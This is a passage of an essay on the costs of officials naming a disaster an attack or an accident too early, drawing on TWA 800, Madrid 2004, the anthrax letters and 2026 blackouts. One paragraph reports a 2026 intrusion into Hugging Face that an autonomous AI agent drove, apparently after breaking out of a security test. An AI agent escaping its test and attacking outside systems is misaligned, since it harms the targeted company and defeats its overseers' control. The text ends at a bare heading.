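# Premature public attribution of disasters: the costs of calling an attack or an accident too early

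## The decision officials face when the cause is unknown

When an airliner crashes or a power grid fails, an official usually has to speak within hours, while investigators need weeks or months to find the cause. The official can tell the public that it was an attack, that it was an accident, or that nobody knows yet. A public attribution is an official statement of what or who caused an event. Governments retaliate based on such statements, police forces open or close inquiries, and airlines and utilities decide whether to look for a saboteur or a worn part.

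Power failures in 2026 drew all three answers. In Guyana, a transmission line tripped at about 8:12 on the morning of 30 October, and the national utility said the same day that it suspected sabotage (Ignite News, *GPL suspects sabotage behind massive power outage*, 2026). In June, the electricity minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu had gone further and blamed "deliberate sabotage" for repeated outages in Chennai (The New Indian Express, *TN Electricity minister alleges 'deliberate sabotage' behind recurring Chennai power cuts*, 2026). Later that month Tanzania's national grid failed, and the state power company blamed a technical fault (Ekonomichna Pravda, *Уся Танзанія опинилась у блекауті*). By the next day the energy minister had formed a special team to establish the exact cause (Lwanji, *Energy Minister forms special probe team into National Grid failure*, 2026). In Malawi, the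 grid went down at 7:11 on a Sunday morning in August, and power had returned to all three regions by 10:34. The utility, Escom, said that it was still investigating the root cause (allAfrica, *Malawi*, 2026).

Any of these statements may turn out to be correct, but the people who made them spoke before an investigation had finished, when every answer carries a risk. An official who says "attack" may send the police after a crime that never took place and invite reprisals against innocent people. One who says "accident" can leave a bomber or an intruder free to try again. Saying "We do not know yet" leaves room for other people's guesses. Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty straight after a cyberattack makes citizens rely on a narrow range of accounts from elites and blame familiar enemies. So officials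 who report the facts and say that nobody has yet established the cause have to compete with speakers who feel no such restraint.

### What happened, whether anyone meant it, and who

An official who calls an event "sabotage" is claiming both that something happened and that someone intended it, which leads listeners to ask who did it. Evidence for the two claims tends to arrive at different times. The Guyanese utility knew almost at once that a line had tripped, but a line can trip because a tree touches it, a relay misfires or somebody has damaged a tower, and engineers cannot tell which from the trip alone. Evidence of intention usually comes from elsewhere, such as tool marks, explosive residue or a log-in at an odd hour. Intention can also be partial. A gunner who shoots down an airliner he mistakes for a bomber meant to fire but did not mean to kill passengers, so an official who says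 "a missile hit the aircraft" is less likely to be wrong than one who adds "terrorism".

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin gives the example of Bill, an office worker who finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his computer. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before, but Susan says she did nothing to it. The investigators know what happened to the file, but not whether Susan forgot, lied or was tricked, or whether an intruder was working under her name. For Lin, attribution has to establish whether the act was deliberate or accidental and, if it was deliberate, distinguish the party who is really responsible from the one who only appears to be.

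Some attacks are much harder to recognise than others. In August 2012 the Shamoon virus disabled more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco and a Qatari gas company, and replaced Aramco's data with an image of a burning American flag. This was clearly an attack, even before anyone had established who sent the virus. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, was designed to look like a malfunction. Just Security's *Cyber Attribution Problems*, quoting the journalist David Sanger, describes code that recorded weeks of normal operation and then, during the attack, sent signals to the control room showing that all was well. Its designers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The Iranians did search banks of 164 machines for signs of sabotage, but by the American account they also fired people.

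The question of who did it can have more than one meaning. Lin imagines an intrusion into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece is controlling. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service. Lin distinguishes the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and says the decision-maker's goal determines which one to identify. Stopping the intrusion requires identifying the machine, but a decision on sanctions requires identifying the responsible party, which cannot be done from computer logs alone.

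In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) define public attribution as a government disclosing information that ties malicious activity to a machine, a perpetrator or a responsible adversary. This definition applies only once someone has found an attack. Crashes and blackouts need a broader definition, because "it was an accident" is also a claim about cause, and officials can get it just as wrong.

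### Three errors, and the call that comes too early

An official makes a wrong attack call by telling the public that an accident was an attack, which was a risk in the early months of the inquiry into TWA Flight 800 in 1996. An official makes a wrong accident call by telling the public that an attack was an accident. The Natanz managers came close to this second error, but as far as the published account shows, their mistake stayed inside the plant. If a minister had blamed faulty centrifuges on television, that would have been a wrong accident call.

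The remaining error is to identify an attack correctly but blame the wrong party. This is easy to do because solid forensic work on what happened makes a much weaker guess about who did it seem more credible. A laboratory that finds explosive on a piece of fuselage has shown that there was a bomb, and people who hear this will more readily believe the next claim about who planted it. Schulzke's point about familiar enemies applies most strongly to this error.

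These are all errors about what happened, and an official can avoid every one of them by luck. A call is premature if an official makes it before the evidence supports it, even if it later proves right. Suppose an official faces ten crashes, the evidence on the first evening makes an attack 60 per cent likely in each, and the official announces an attack every time. On average, six announcements will be right and four wrong. But the official had the same grounds for all ten, so if 60 per cent was too little for the four, it was too little for the six. Judging the announcements by how they turned out means praising and condemning the same decision. It also does damage over time, because an official whose hunch proved right is likely to trust the next one more.

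Whether 60 per cent is too little depends on how much harm each error does and how much harm the official does by waiting, as well as on the evidence.

### Suspecting, protecting and telling the public

Officials can usually act without naming a cause. An investigator can hold a working hypothesis, an airport can tighten its screening and a minister can address the nation, and none of these acts requires the others. Part of the pressure to name a cause comes from a feeling that nobody can act without one.

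A working hypothesis also needs less evidence than a public attribution. It only has to be plausible enough to be worth testing, and the investigator can drop it the same afternoon without consequence. It helps to consider a rival hypothesis as well. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations of AI systems, lists hostile causes such as poisoned training data and adds a null hypothesis, in which the system worked as built and did harm without any attack. A crash investigator who lists a bomb as a possible cause likewise needs to list the possibility that there was no attack.

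Protective measures must be worth their expense and disruption, and many are small burdens compared with the harm they might prevent. Some, called no-regret measures, are worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. Aviation rules require investigators to act on suspicion. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation body, sets the international rules for air accident investigation in *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), better known as Annex 13. An investigator who merely suspects unlawful interference, such as hijacking or sabotage, must immediately ensure that the aviation security authorities are informed. According to an ICAO training slide on the rule, investigators need not be "absolutely sure", and interference may have taken place without causing the crash. The security authorities can use the warning, and the public need not be told yet.

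A cyber case from July 2026 shows that an organisation can protect its systems before it knows who or what is responsible for an intrusion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. It closed the vulnerable routes, rebuilt the affected infrastructure, replaced compromised credentials, brought in outside forensic experts and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. On 16 July the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end, but that the company did not know which model the agent was using. The following Tuesday OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had broken out of a security test, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue,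 triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face's repairs would have been just as useful against a criminal gang.

Officials cannot take back a public attribution as cleanly as they can drop a private suspicion or lift a protective measure. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff separates "sense-making", or establishing what happened, from "meaning-making", or deliberately influencing how others interpret it, and he counts public attribution as meaning-making. Egloff and Smeets list three options for a government that has established what happened, which are to publish the finding, raise it privately with the adversary, or keep it within government and perhaps its partners. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better. After a crash or a blackout, officials have fewer options because everyone already knows that something terrible has happened. They can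 keep a hypothesis private but can hardly say nothing at all.

### Why a safety agency and the police both turn up

Accidents and attacks have different investigators because a safety agency looks for causes to prevent a repeat, while the police look for a culprit whom a court can convict. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, finds their probable cause and recommends changes. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates federal crimes, can take over the lead from the NTSB when a crash may have been caused by an intentional criminal act. The NTSB states in *The Investigative Process*, "We do not investigate criminal activity."

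Annex 13 makes the same distinction internationally. Under its rules, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, and investigators must keep their work separate from any proceedings that apportion blame. The rules define "causes" so that identifying one does not imply fault. A safety investigator who finds a worn seal, a skipped inspection and a confusing manual can therefore recommend three changes and consider the job well done, while a detective with the same findings may have no case. A prosecutor can convict a bomber without anyone closing the gap in baggage screening that let the bomb through, which a safety agency would consider a failure.

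An official who says "attack" in the first hours implies that the police should lead the investigation, and changes the position of every mechanic and controller whom investigators are about to interview. In a blackout, the speaker may also have a stake in the answer. The utility is often the first to give a cause, as it was in Guyana and Tanzania. It is the injured party if there was an attack, but people will question its maintenance if there was no saboteur. This doesn't mean the utility is wrong, but it is a reason to check its account against its logs.

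### Why crashes and blackouts are useful cases

Crashes and blackouts are good cases for studying early statements because people demand an explanation long before investigators can provide one. Crash investigators have to recover wreckage, read flight recorders and interview witnesses, and engineers studying a grid failure have to combine logs from many control rooms and substations into a single sequence, sometimes accurate to a fraction of a second. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, Annex 13 recommends a written preliminary report of established facts within thirty days, and it calls for a final report within twelve months if possible. The NTSB generally aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

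Either an attack or an accident is a reasonable first suspicion, because both have caused disasters before. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, while the 2003 North American blackout began with failures at an Ohio utility. Investigations usually end in a published report, so readers can compare the first statements with the eventual finding. But people remember the spectacular mistakes, so a list of famous cases shows how a wrong call happens and what harm it does but is little help in estimating how often officials are right on the first evening.

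When investigators examine a cyber incident rather than broken metal, an opponent may be trying to mislead them. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, designed their attack to look like incompetence.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or may have caused serious harm through attack, misuse, malfunction or its own unintended action. Such an incident leaves officials with the same choice of words, and with the added difficulty that evidence of which system acted is not evidence of why. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) bases its analysis of this year's cases on that distinction. Which of the rules developed for crashes, blackouts and cyberattacks would help someone who has to speak about an AI incident before anyone knows its cause?

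## What it costs to call an accident an attack

Wrongly calling an accident an attack can invite reprisals, send detectives after a crime that never happened, frighten travellers away from a safe form of transport, and leave the real fault in service. When the truth comes out, the public has less reason to believe the next announcement. The crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 is relevant to nearly all of these harms, although no official ever formally declared it an attack. Because the FBI pursued the possibility for 16 months, the case helps to separate the harm caused by suspicion alone from the harm that requires a public statement.

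### Why the FBI suspected a bomb or a missile

Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island on the evening of 17 July 1996, about 12 minutes after leaving Kennedy airport. All 230 people aboard died. The pilots had sent no distress call, and many witnesses described a flare-like object in the sky before the fireball. Two days later, missile specialists from the Defense Intelligence Agency joined FBI agents for witness interviews and told the agents that many of the descriptions fitted a shoulder-launched missile very well. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000) includes this account, which Lewis Schiliro, who directed the FBI's first response, gave to senators in 1999.

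The timing of the crash and the way the plane broke up also made an attack easy to believe. Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, was on trial in New York for a plot to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific. Three weeks before the crash, a truck bomb had killed 19 American servicemen at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia, and the Olympic Games were about to open in Atlanta. The nose of the 747 had broken off in flight, as Pan Am 103's had over Lockerbie. In CNN's *No Survivors* (2006), President Clinton's chief of staff, Leon Panetta, recalled that the first assumption in such a case is a deliberate act.

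Past cases gave this assumption some support. The FBI reviewed ten earlier airline bombings spread over 14 years. The NTSB, looking back over several decades, later counted an average of one airliner fuel-tank explosion every four and a half years, or about three in 14 years. The comparison is rough, because the FBI chose its cases to study bombers' methods, not to estimate a rate. Still, it was reasonable on the first night to think a bomb likelier than a fuel-tank explosion.

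The best evidence for a missile was a streak that witnesses saw rise a few seconds before two fireballs. According to CIA's *The Crash of TWA Flight 800*, the streak was burning fuel trailing from an aircraft that had already exploded. A man in a beachfront flat heard loud bangs just after the burning wreckage hit the water. Sound took 49 seconds to travel the ten miles or so from the explosion to him, so the aircraft must have exploded about 49 seconds before it hit the water. The fireballs appeared about 42 seconds after the explosion, when the left wing tore off. The CIA sent its conclusion to the FBI on 28 March 1997, more than eight months after the crash.

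### Retaliation

According to CNN, White House officials discussed bombing targets in Iran and elsewhere on the first night. One man interviewed for the programme agreed that the country could have gone to war if it had known who was responsible. Some of the bereaved wanted that too, including Wayne Rogers, who lost a daughter and two granddaughters and recalled wanting to bomb whoever had done it.

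Nothing came of this, partly because nobody credible claimed responsibility and the salvage ships brought up no sign of a bomb. Officials had also not committed themselves in public. A president who has told the country that a foreign state destroyed an airliner will find it very hard not to respond, and nobody can undo an air strike if investigators later find that a fuel tank exploded by itself.

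The United States went to war in 1898 after an official finding of attack, although it is still unclear whether the finding was wrong. The battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February, killing about 260 of her crew. In March a US naval court of inquiry found that a mine outside the hull had set off the forward magazines, but it did not say who had laid the mine. Newspapers and many politicians blamed Spain, which then ruled Cuba, and Congress declared war in April. Spanish investigators had concluded that the explosion began inside the ship.

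Later inquiries disagreed about the cause. A second American board examined the raised wreck in 1911 and again blamed an external explosion, but put it in a different part of the hull. In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* that the explosion was internal, most likely because a coal bunker fire heated the adjacent magazine. Engineers commissioned by National Geographic for the centenary found that either a bunker fire or a mine could have caused the explosion. C. Thomas, a security strategist, writes in The Christian Science Monitor's *Before pointing fingers after cyberattacks, Remember the Maine* that no investigation has conclusively established the cause.

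The 1898 finding was therefore premature, and possibly wrong. It was not the only cause of the war, since many Americans were already angry about Spain's treatment of Cuban rebels and civilians. But the court gave an official basis to an accusation that much of the public already wanted to make.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 is a clearer example of retaliation for something that did not happen. American commanders reported a second North Vietnamese attack on their destroyers, and US aircraft bombed North Vietnam within about a day. Congress authorised wider force the same week. Thomas notes that the later explanation for the report was radar anomalies. The case shows how little time a government may leave for checking when it believes it has been attacked, although no accident was involved.

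### The announcement the FBI did not make

FBI chemists found traces of high explosive on the wreckage of Flight 800 three times in the first weeks. William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist, told senators that he was sceptical each time because the metal around the traces showed none of the damage that a bomb causes. He compared this to finding explosive residue inside a cardboard box whose sides had not even bulged. After the third find, he testified, James Kallstrom, the head of the FBI's New York office, told him excitedly that they now had proof of a bomb. Tobin thought Kallstrom was about to announce a bomb and warned him that he would not support the announcement on scientific grounds.

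Tobin inferred this partly from Kallstrom's excitement and his clothes, which Tobin associated with press conferences. Donald Kerr, who became head of the FBI laboratory the following year, described a careful process in which senior scientists and commanders weighed the findings together. Whichever account is closer to the truth, the FBI's public statements were restrained. On 23 and 30 August, it reported finding microscopic traces of explosive of unknown origin and said it could not conclude that an explosive device had brought down the aircraft.

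In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disclosed that the aircraft had been used in June for an exercise in which a police dog searched for explosives. The slides in NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* list that exercise as a possible source of the traces, along with earlier troop flights and the recovery operation. The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800* (1999), an article sympathetic to Kallstrom, objected that the officer in charge of the dog had not noted the aircraft's tail number and might have used another jet parked nearby. If the FBI had announced a bomb in August, it would have staked its reputation on residue whose origin people were still disputing three years later, and evidence from the metal would have contradicted the announcement within weeks.

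### What the criminal inquiry used up

The FBI suspended its criminal inquiry on 18 November 1997, having found no evidence of a crime. It said its investigators had conducted more than 7,000 interviews, traced the luggage and cargo, checked reports of stolen boats, and obtained 20,000 records of vessels that had passed under three Long Island drawbridges. They also detonated shoulder-fired missiles inside aircraft fuselages in Arizona to compare the damage with that in the wreckage.

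Kerr told the senators that the FBI had moved several of the examiners and evidence technicians who did this work to New York from the investigation of a real attack, the Khobar Towers bombing, and had brought others from Atlanta. About a week after they arrived on Long Island, a bomb went off in Atlanta's Centennial Olympic Park.

The cost of the attack theory is harder to state because the published figures cover the whole investigation. John Goglia, a former member of the NTSB's board, puts the total at more than $50 million in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006), while The American Spectator gives $35 million. Both totals include salvaging the wreckage from about 120 feet of water, which an ordinary accident investigation would also have needed. Some of the police spending also helped the safety investigators. According to The American Spectator, Kallstrom wanted to rebuild the aircraft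 in a hangar, against the wishes of the NTSB's chairman. But Goglia says the rebuilt fuselage, on which metallurgists had stuck arrows showing the direction of each force, pointed to the centre fuel tank.

The FBI could probably have cut its effort much earlier. Tobin testified that by mid-September 1996 the bomb technicians, the metallurgists and the NTSB all agreed that the wreckage showed no damage from a bomb or missile. He had advised the FBI to leave one metallurgist and a few local agents on the case and send more people only if something suspicious turned up. In his view, most of the FBI's work in the last 14 months was unnecessary. But in June 1997 the NTSB's chairman was still telling Congress about six possible scenarios, including a missile exploding near the aircraft and a small charge near the tank. Tobin replied that the NTSB had to keep every possibility open because it could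 not explain what had ignited the fuel.

Schiliro defended the inquiry on other grounds, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of a terrorist with a missile under one of the country's busiest flight paths justified an immediate and aggressive investigation. That is a good argument for investigating but a very poor one for announcing an attack, because at those odds the announcement would be wrong nine times out of ten.

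### Whether the attack theory delayed the fuel-tank fix

Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 1999 hearing, made the more serious charge that the FBI had risked public safety by holding back a report that pointed to mechanical failure. In that report, fire investigators at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) concluded on 20 January 1997 that a fuel-air explosion in the centre tank had destroyed the aircraft. When the ATF tried to deliver the report to the FBI on 13 March, Kallstrom at first refused to accept it. Andrew Vita, the ATF's head of field operations, wrote in his notes that perhaps 100 aircraft in the United States shared the design, and that his agency was under orders to keep the information from the proper authorities "for no compelling good reason".

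Kallstrom was thinking of a possible trial. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the accused, so a government report blaming the fuel tank would have gone to the lawyers of anyone the FBI charged. In a letter dated 17 March he called the report "unsolicited and premature", and he told The American Spectator that tons of the aircraft were still under water when the ATF wrote it. His objection had some merit, since Vita acknowledged that his investigators had not identified the spark and that some of the tank's pumps and probes were still missing. The ATF turned out to be right about the tank, but it may not have had enough evidence in January to rule out everything else. None of this justified the FBI keeping the report from the NTSB, which needed the information whether or not it was ready for a courtroom.

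The FBI insisted that it had passed the report on. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, checked this claim for its briefing *FBI* (1999) and found that the NTSB had no record of receiving the report from the FBI. Kallstrom's letter was still in the FBI's file, unsigned, and an FBI official conceded that it might be an original that had never been sent. Raymond Kelly, a senior Treasury official and a long-time friend of Kallstrom's, told the GAO that, at Kallstrom's request, he had ordered the ATF to deliver the report only to the FBI. The evidence therefore supports Grassley's claim that the report did not reach the NTSB through official channels, although the cause may have been a clerical error.

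His claim that this endangered passengers is much weaker. The ATF gave the NTSB an unofficial copy of the report, and Vita testified that NTSB staff had worked with his investigators and already knew what it contained. On 13 December 1996, five weeks before the ATF investigators signed the report, the NTSB had also recommended that the FAA stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures of fuel and air in their tanks. It suggested filling the empty space with nitrogen, which does not burn, and insulating the tanks from hot equipment nearby.

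The NTSB could make this recommendation without knowing whether the crash was an accident. The FAA's request for comments on it, published on 3 April (Federal Register, 1997), still listed a missile, a bomb and a mechanical failure as possible sources of ignition. A tank without flammable vapour cannot explode in this way, whether the spark comes from a frayed wire or a missile fragment. The recommendation was therefore close to a no-regret measure, although airlines disputed that it was worth the money.

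Cost delayed the fuel tank changes for much longer than the FBI did. Two FAA advisory committees judged nitrogen systems impractical at a cost of $5 billion to $20 billion, according to CNN. In March 2001 a Thai Airways jet exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing one person. Thai officials first suspected a bomb meant for the prime minister, who had been due to board, but investigators traced the explosion to the centre fuel tank. Claims Journal's *NTSB Seeks FAA Action on Fuel Tank Flammability Recommendations* (2005) reported that in July 2005 the NTSB's acting chairman complained that the FAA had done "almost nothing" on the recommendation. The government issued the rule in July 2008, and the NTSB's announcement, reprinted as Thomasnet's *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement in Aviation*, described it as a response to the 1996 recommendation.

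The FBI left the TWA 800 case in November 1997, more than ten years before the delay ended. Even if its inquiry had stopped all work on fuel tanks until then, it would account for about 11 months of a delay of nearly 12 years. The inquiry probably caused less delay than that, but it may have caused some. The GAO found that the NTSB could not cite its unofficial copy of the ATF report when it pressed the FAA to make airlines act faster. An FBI memo attacked the December recommendation as a "speculative theory", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*. A regulator could have used that disagreement as a reason to wait. The FBI's control of the hangar may also have slowed the NTSB before December. Michael Marx, then the NTSB's chief metallurgist, testified that he could not take his own photographs of the wreckage, and he never received some that he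 had requested.

Other safety information took longer to arrive for reasons unrelated to the attack theory. Boeing studied the heating of centre fuel tanks in 1980, but the NTSB did not receive that study until June 1999, according to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999).

### A false alarm at an Illinois waterworks

The stakes were much lower in November 2011, when investigators raised a false alarm over a failed pump at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman went through the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address, made five months earlier under the user name of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the system.

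Analysts at the state's fusion centre, an office that pools intelligence from police and federal agencies, combined these facts and reported that hackers in Russia had stolen passwords from the contractor, entered the system and switched it on and off until the pump burned out. They wrote the report for other officials, but a security consultant, Joe Weiss, obtained it and made its contents public. Newspapers soon described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sent investigators, who announced before the end of the month that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

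Mimlitz had made the connection himself while on holiday in Russia with his family, after the utility asked him to look at some data, Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in November 2011. Nobody had telephoned him before the analysts wrote their report.

The analysts were right that the pump had failed and that somebody had logged in from Russia with a contractor's user name. But they guessed that a thief had used the name, and that the log-in had caused the failure five months later. If each guess had a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other, the whole story had a 25% chance of being true. A detailed story can seem more convincing than "we don't know", even though each guessed detail makes it less likely to be right.

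The direct harm was small, a few days' work for federal investigators and some embarrassment for the analysts. The larger risk was that fewer people would believe the next warning. Thomas lists the pump alongside a similar case from Brazil. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, blamed hackers for blackouts there in 2005, which were later attributed to soot on the insulators.

### Blaming the wrong attacker in Madrid

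On 11 March 2004, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid, killing more than 190 people. This was plainly an attack, but the government was wrong about who had done it. Early that afternoon the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, said he had no doubt that it was ETA, the Basque separatist group that had been killing people in Spain for decades. The foreign ministry told Spanish ambassadors to blame ETA too, and the UN Security Council condemned the group by name that day.

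The government had some reason to suspect ETA. Less than two weeks earlier, police had stopped a van carrying half a tonne of the group's explosives to Madrid, and the head of the Basque regional government also blamed ETA that morning. But the same day, police found detonators and a tape of Koran verses in another van, near the station where the bombers had boarded. On 13 March, after the government had spent two days defending its claim, police arrested the first suspects in what proved to be an Islamist plot. Blaming a familiar enemy is a common mistake. Some Iranian officials, for example, blamed Israel for the Kerman bombings of January 2024 before the Islamic State group claimed them.

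Spain held a general election on 14 March. Most polls before the bombings had put the governing Popular Party ahead, but the Socialists won by 42.6 per cent to 37.7. Many voters believed the government had blamed ETA because an Islamist attack would remind people of its unpopular support for the war in Iraq.

José Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, estimated the effect of the attack by comparing Spaniards living abroad who had sent in their votes before 11 March with voters in Spain, who voted three days after the bombs. He measured how each group's vote had changed since earlier elections, assuming that the two would have moved in parallel without the attack. He found that the attack had a large effect and that the Popular Party would have won without it. Valentina Bali (2007), in *Terror and Elections*, used a post-election survey and found that the attack brought out people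 who vote less often, such as the young and the less educated, as well as people on the centre and left.

Neither design isolates the effect of the wrong accusation. Montalvo's comparison captures everything that happened between the two votes, including the shock of the bombs, the reminder of Iraq and anger at how the government had handled the news. Bali relied on people's memories of their reasons. A government that had said "we do not know yet" might still have lost, because voters would have connected an Islamist attack with Iraq. It would at least have avoided being accused of lying about the bombers to win an election.

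The FBI avoided a wrong announcement after Flight 800 but still faced distrust. Pierre Salinger, a former White House press secretary, claimed that a US Navy missile had hit the aircraft, and ten years later CNN interviewed a bereaved father who believed the same. Goglia traces many of these theories to inaccurate news reports from the first months, when people who knew only a fragment of the evidence were talking to reporters. Psychologists have found in experiments that people keep relying on a claim after hearing it retracted. But officials never claimed that Flight 800 was attacked, so they had nothing to retract, and the distrust is better evidence about the effects of leaks and long uncertainty than about those of wrong announcements.

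### Fear and the roads

Fear is the only harm for which researchers have estimated deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 additional people had died on the roads, more than the passengers killed on the four hijacked aircraft. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 additional deaths.

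In *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) adjusted for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. Their estimate for the last months of 2001 is nearly three times Gigerenzer's, mainly because the two methods give different figures for deaths in a normal autumn. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) questioned the explanation for the rise. They found that it was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, where more drivers were also drunk or on drugs, and they suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

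These deaths followed a real attack, which killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September, much of it on live television. They show how much harm fear can do, but not how much a mistaken report of an attack would do. A false report that a bomb had destroyed one airliner would probably frighten fewer people, and for a shorter time if officials corrected it quickly. Some travellers also avoid flying after any crash, so the wrong call is responsible only for the extra avoidance caused by the word "attack", which none of these studies measured.

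## What it costs to call an attack an accident

When officials wrongly call an attack an accident, they encourage people to carry on as before. Workers go back to their desks, cleaners clear the scene, detectives stay away and the attackers have time to plan another attack. If the truth comes out, the public also learns that its officials were either mistaken or lying, and it forgives a mistake more easily than a lie.

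### People who stay within reach of a second attack

A hijacked airliner hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46:40 a.m. on 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror* reports that at 8:49 the South Tower's deputy fire safety director told his North Tower counterpart that he would not clear the building until he heard from a fire chief or someone similar. At about the same time, a public-address announcement told people in the South Tower that the incident was in the other building, that their own building was safe, and that they should stay in their offices or return to them.

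Many did. Brian Clark, who worked on the 84th floor, remembered hearing that anyone already on the way out could use the re-entry doors and the lifts to go back, according to American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground*. Stanley Praimnath, who worked for a bank in the same tower, had reached the ground-floor turnstiles when a security guard asked where he was going. He said he had seen fireballs coming down. The guard told him the building was safe and sent him back to his office.

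The fire chiefs in the North Tower disagreed, and by 8:57 they had asked building staff and a Port Authority police officer to evacuate the South Tower too. At 9:00 the Port Authority's police commander at the site ordered all civilians out of the whole complex, but he gave the order on a radio channel that the South Tower's deputy director could not hear. At about 9:02 a new announcement said that people could begin an orderly evacuation if conditions warranted it. The second aircraft struck floors 77 to 85 at 9:03:11. Hundreds of people were waiting for lifts in the 78th-floor lobby, and many of them died.

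The loudspeaker advice to stay in the South Tower was sensible only if the danger was confined to the North Tower, as it would be after an accident, though nobody on the loudspeaker had called the first crash an accident. Evacuation has its own dangers, and many of the injuries in the 1993 bombing of the same towers happened on the way out. The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody giving advice that morning, including the fire chiefs, had contemplated a second plane. The chiefs were right to want the South Tower evacuated, but they wanted this because they thought the first impact had made the entire complex unsafe, not because they suspected an attack.

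No one can say how many people died because of the announcement. About 600 of the South Tower's occupants died, nearly all on the impact floors or above. Some had never started to leave, and others were already on their way down when the aircraft hit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later estimated that about three-quarters of those who had been above the 78th floor got below it in time. Many of them had left before the announcement or ignored it. Morgan Stanley, which occupied more than 20 floors, evacuated because its own security staff decided to.

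### Attackers who remain free

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, caught salmonella, most of them from restaurant salad bars. State health officials decided that restaurant workers with poor hygiene had probably spread it. According to a 1997 paper by Thomas Török and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, investigators had doubted that the outbreak was deliberate because nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand, some of the restaurant workers had fallen ill before their customers, and there was no record of an earlier attack like it.

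Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh at a nearby commune had in fact contaminated the salad bars to test a way of keeping other residents from voting in a county election. This became known a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Police then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. In the meantime, members of the group had plotted to murder the US attorney for Oregon and tried to kill Rajneesh's doctor.

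The officials' conclusion was only partly to blame for the delay. Many people in the town suspected the commune from the start, and a congressman accused it in the House of Representatives in February 1985. But when the state has attributed an outbreak to unwashed hands, a judge will rarely authorise a search for a culprit.

### The stream in North Carolina

On 4 October 2001, officials confirmed that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida tabloid publisher, had inhalation anthrax. At a White House briefing that day, Tommy Thompson, the secretary of health and human services, said it appeared to be an isolated case with no evidence of terrorism. He added that Stevens, who died the next day, had drunk water from a stream while travelling in North Carolina.

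The stream was a poor explanation even on the evidence available that afternoon. People catch inhalational anthrax by breathing in spores, not by swallowing them. Doctors had recorded only 18 cases in the United States in the twentieth century, mostly among people who worked with animal hair or hides, and the last was in 1976. Larry Bush, the doctor who recognised the disease, had suspected bioterrorism from the start. By 7 October, investigators had found spores on Stevens's keyboard and in the nose of a colleague who handled the post.

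Someone had posted anthrax to news organisations in September and sent more to two senators in letters postmarked 9 October. In all, 22 people fell ill and five died. It would be unfair to blame those deaths on Thompson, because investigators had already found the spores in Stevens's office and the FBI was involved by the time the second batch went out. Two of the dead worked at the Brentwood mail centre in Washington. Health officials knew by then that the letters were an attack, but the centre stayed open because they wrongly believed that spores would not escape from a sealed envelope.

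The lasting damage was to trust. *In Their Own Words* (2005), by Janice Blanchard and colleagues, reports on focus groups with a few dozen Brentwood postal workers and a handful of Senate staff. The postal workers were bitter that Senate employees had received tests and antibiotics days before they did, and they no longer trusted what health agencies said. Such small groups cannot represent the public, and the participants had more serious reasons to be angry than Thompson's remark about a stream. Still, the remark made later reassurances a little harder to believe. Thompson could have said "we don't yet know how he caught it," which would have been true and served just as well.

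### When the speaker has something to hide

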